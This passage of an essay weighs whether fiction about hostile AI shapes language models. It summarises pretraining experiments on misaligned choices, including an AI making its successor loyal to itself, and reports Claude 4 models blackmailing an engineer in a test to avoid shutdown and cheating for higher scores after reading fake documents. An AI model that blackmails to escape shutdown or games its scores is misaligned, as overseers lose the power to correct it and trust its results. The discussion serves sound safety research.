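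This is a good argument against vague caveats, but numbers can make a note more alarming, since "about 40%" is harder to dismiss than "disturbingly plausible". Harms wanted the warning about the scenario's speed to be more visible, so he evidently saw no conflict between stating the danger plainly and the timing accurately.

Researchers who publish fiction should help prevent and correct misreadings, even if they have included a disclaimer. Writing down a probability takes them a minute, and nobody else can do it for them. They also benefit from the attention that exaggerated descriptions bring, so they shouldn't leave all the corrections to others. They can't prevent every misreading, since some people will misunderstand a text because it suits them, and reporters made mistakes about *AI 2027* that they could have avoided by reading the ending.

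In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare manifesto-style texts by MIRI, by Marc Andreessen, an investor who wants faster technological progress, and by a research institute concerned with AI's present harms. They argue that such accounts tend to present AI's course as already fixed, and so narrow the range of policies people consider. They examined only one text from each camp, none of them fiction, and didn't measure any effect on a government. Still, a story has only one sequence of events, so it could easily give the same impression of inevitability. Adding a second ending or a sentence about where events might have gone differently would help.

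### When AI models read the stories

Companies train AI models on text from the internet, including stories about hostile AIs. Some people worry that a model will learn from these stories how an AI is supposed to behave. If so, a story written to prevent an AI takeover could make one slightly more likely, and a note to human readers would not change that.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training four small language models from scratch. One learned from ordinary web text. For another, they removed nearly all discussion of AI, discarding about 9% of the main training data. The other two got ordinary text plus many AI-written documents about AIs that behaved either badly or well in high-stakes situations. These documents made up about 1% of the training text and included research papers, news articles and textbook chapters as well as science fiction.

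The researchers then gave each model thousands of questions, each describing a scenario with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. They had an AI system write the questions based on popular works on AI safety. One question came from a passage in *AI 2027* in which Agent-4 prepares to build its successor. The model had to choose whether to make its own successor loyal to its developers or to itself. The added documents covered the situations in some of the questions but not others.

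| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the added documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Almost no text about AI | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Training on text about AI clearly affected the models' answers, but the documents about bad behaviour had the smallest effect. They raised the rate of bad answers by six percentage points on the situations they covered and did not raise it on the others. The model trained with the extra bad examples did about as badly as random guessing, which would give 50%.

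The amount of text matters too. Clymer's story takes about 50 minutes to read aloud, which is perhaps 7,500 words, or 10,000 of the word fragments called tokens that models learn from. The documents about badly behaved AIs came to about 5.5 billion tokens, so matching them would take

5,500,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 550,000

stories as long as Clymer's. The experiment also can't show that fiction is worse than other writing, because the filter removed safety research and news about AI along with the novels.

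All four models then went through the kind of further training companies use to make a model helpful and safe. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained on text about well-behaved AIs. Even the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing many examples of bad behaviour early may make it easier to train away later. But other ways of adding the bad examples caused a lasting increase in misaligned behaviour, so this result isn't a reason to write more of them.

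Anthropic found signs of a similar effect in its own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. They concluded that the models' safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. A model in an unfamiliar situation where it could act on its own seemed to treat the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and to act the way an AI in such a story would. The models behaved worse when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude.

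The researchers wrote that the model "most likely" learned these expectations from science fiction. To change those expectations, they trained a model on 14 million tokens of new stories about AIs that behave well. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, but misbehaviour in the tests fell significantly. A larger collection of such stories and documents about Claude's constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later training.

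By the same rough measure, 14 million tokens is only about 1,400 stories of Clymer's length. Fiction can evidently affect a model when a developer selects it and trains on it separately near the end of training, which is very different from one story appearing somewhere in a large part of the internet.

Other training data also reduced misbehaviour, some of it more efficiently than stories. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on examples of an AI refusing temptations much like those in the tests, misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the AI in the examples also explained its values. They got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations, 3 million tokens in total, in which the AI advises a person facing an ethical dilemma. So the model improved most when its training data included reasons, whether or not they came in a story.

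None of this proves that science fiction caused the blackmail. Good stories can improve a model's behaviour even if bad stories didn't damage it, and the researchers didn't retrain Claude without science fiction to test this. They mostly blame the gap in their own safety training. Ars Technica was unfair to novelists when it mentioned only the fiction in its headline, *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026).

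The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, had already answered people who told it not to publish for fear of giving AIs ideas. Its post *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that later training matters far more than anything a model reads on the internet. It points out that Claude 4 mostly behaved like the helpful assistant Anthropic had trained, not like the Terminator. It also discusses an Anthropic experiment in which Claude read fake documents claiming that Claude constantly cheats to get a higher score. Claude then cheated more, but even simple training in how to behave removed most of the effect.

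Claude 4 turned out to be an unlucky example, because Kutasov and colleagues later traced its blackmail in tests to expectations from early training. A reader had warned the team about this, suggesting that a model falls back on characters it has read about whenever its later training doesn't cover a situation. But the same research supports the team's claim that developers can correct the problem.

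AI Futures Project also called its scenario "a drop in the ocean" beside the thousands of existing stories about good and bad AIs. The numbers above support this for any single work. The argument is weaker for the genre as a whole, since every author can make it. The team admitted in a footnote that its scenario could be an exception if it proved eerily accurate, because an AI might then recognise itself in the story. An expert had also told the team that writing about a specific real model was riskier than writing about AIs in general. Authors can easily avoid that risk by inventing a name, as Clymer did with U3.

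Authors who are still worried can ask developers not to train on their stories. Researchers who publish test questions for AI often include a "canary", a unique string of characters that lets a developer find the text and remove it. Authors could add one to a story. A canary works only if developers look for it, and people leave it out, as they do disclaimers, when they copy or summarise the text. A developer who removed the original of Clymer's story would still have all of it in a podcast transcript and its plot in a bibliography.

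In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, adding documents about well-behaved AIs helped far more than removing almost everything about AI, even though text about hostile AIs stayed in the data. Doing both worked about as well as only adding documents. Adding them only in the last tenth of the initial training still gave most of the benefit, so a company could do this without starting again. Average scores on tests of general ability fell by at most four percentage points. Companies can therefore do far more about this problem than novelists can, without anyone having to stop writing about AIs that go wrong.
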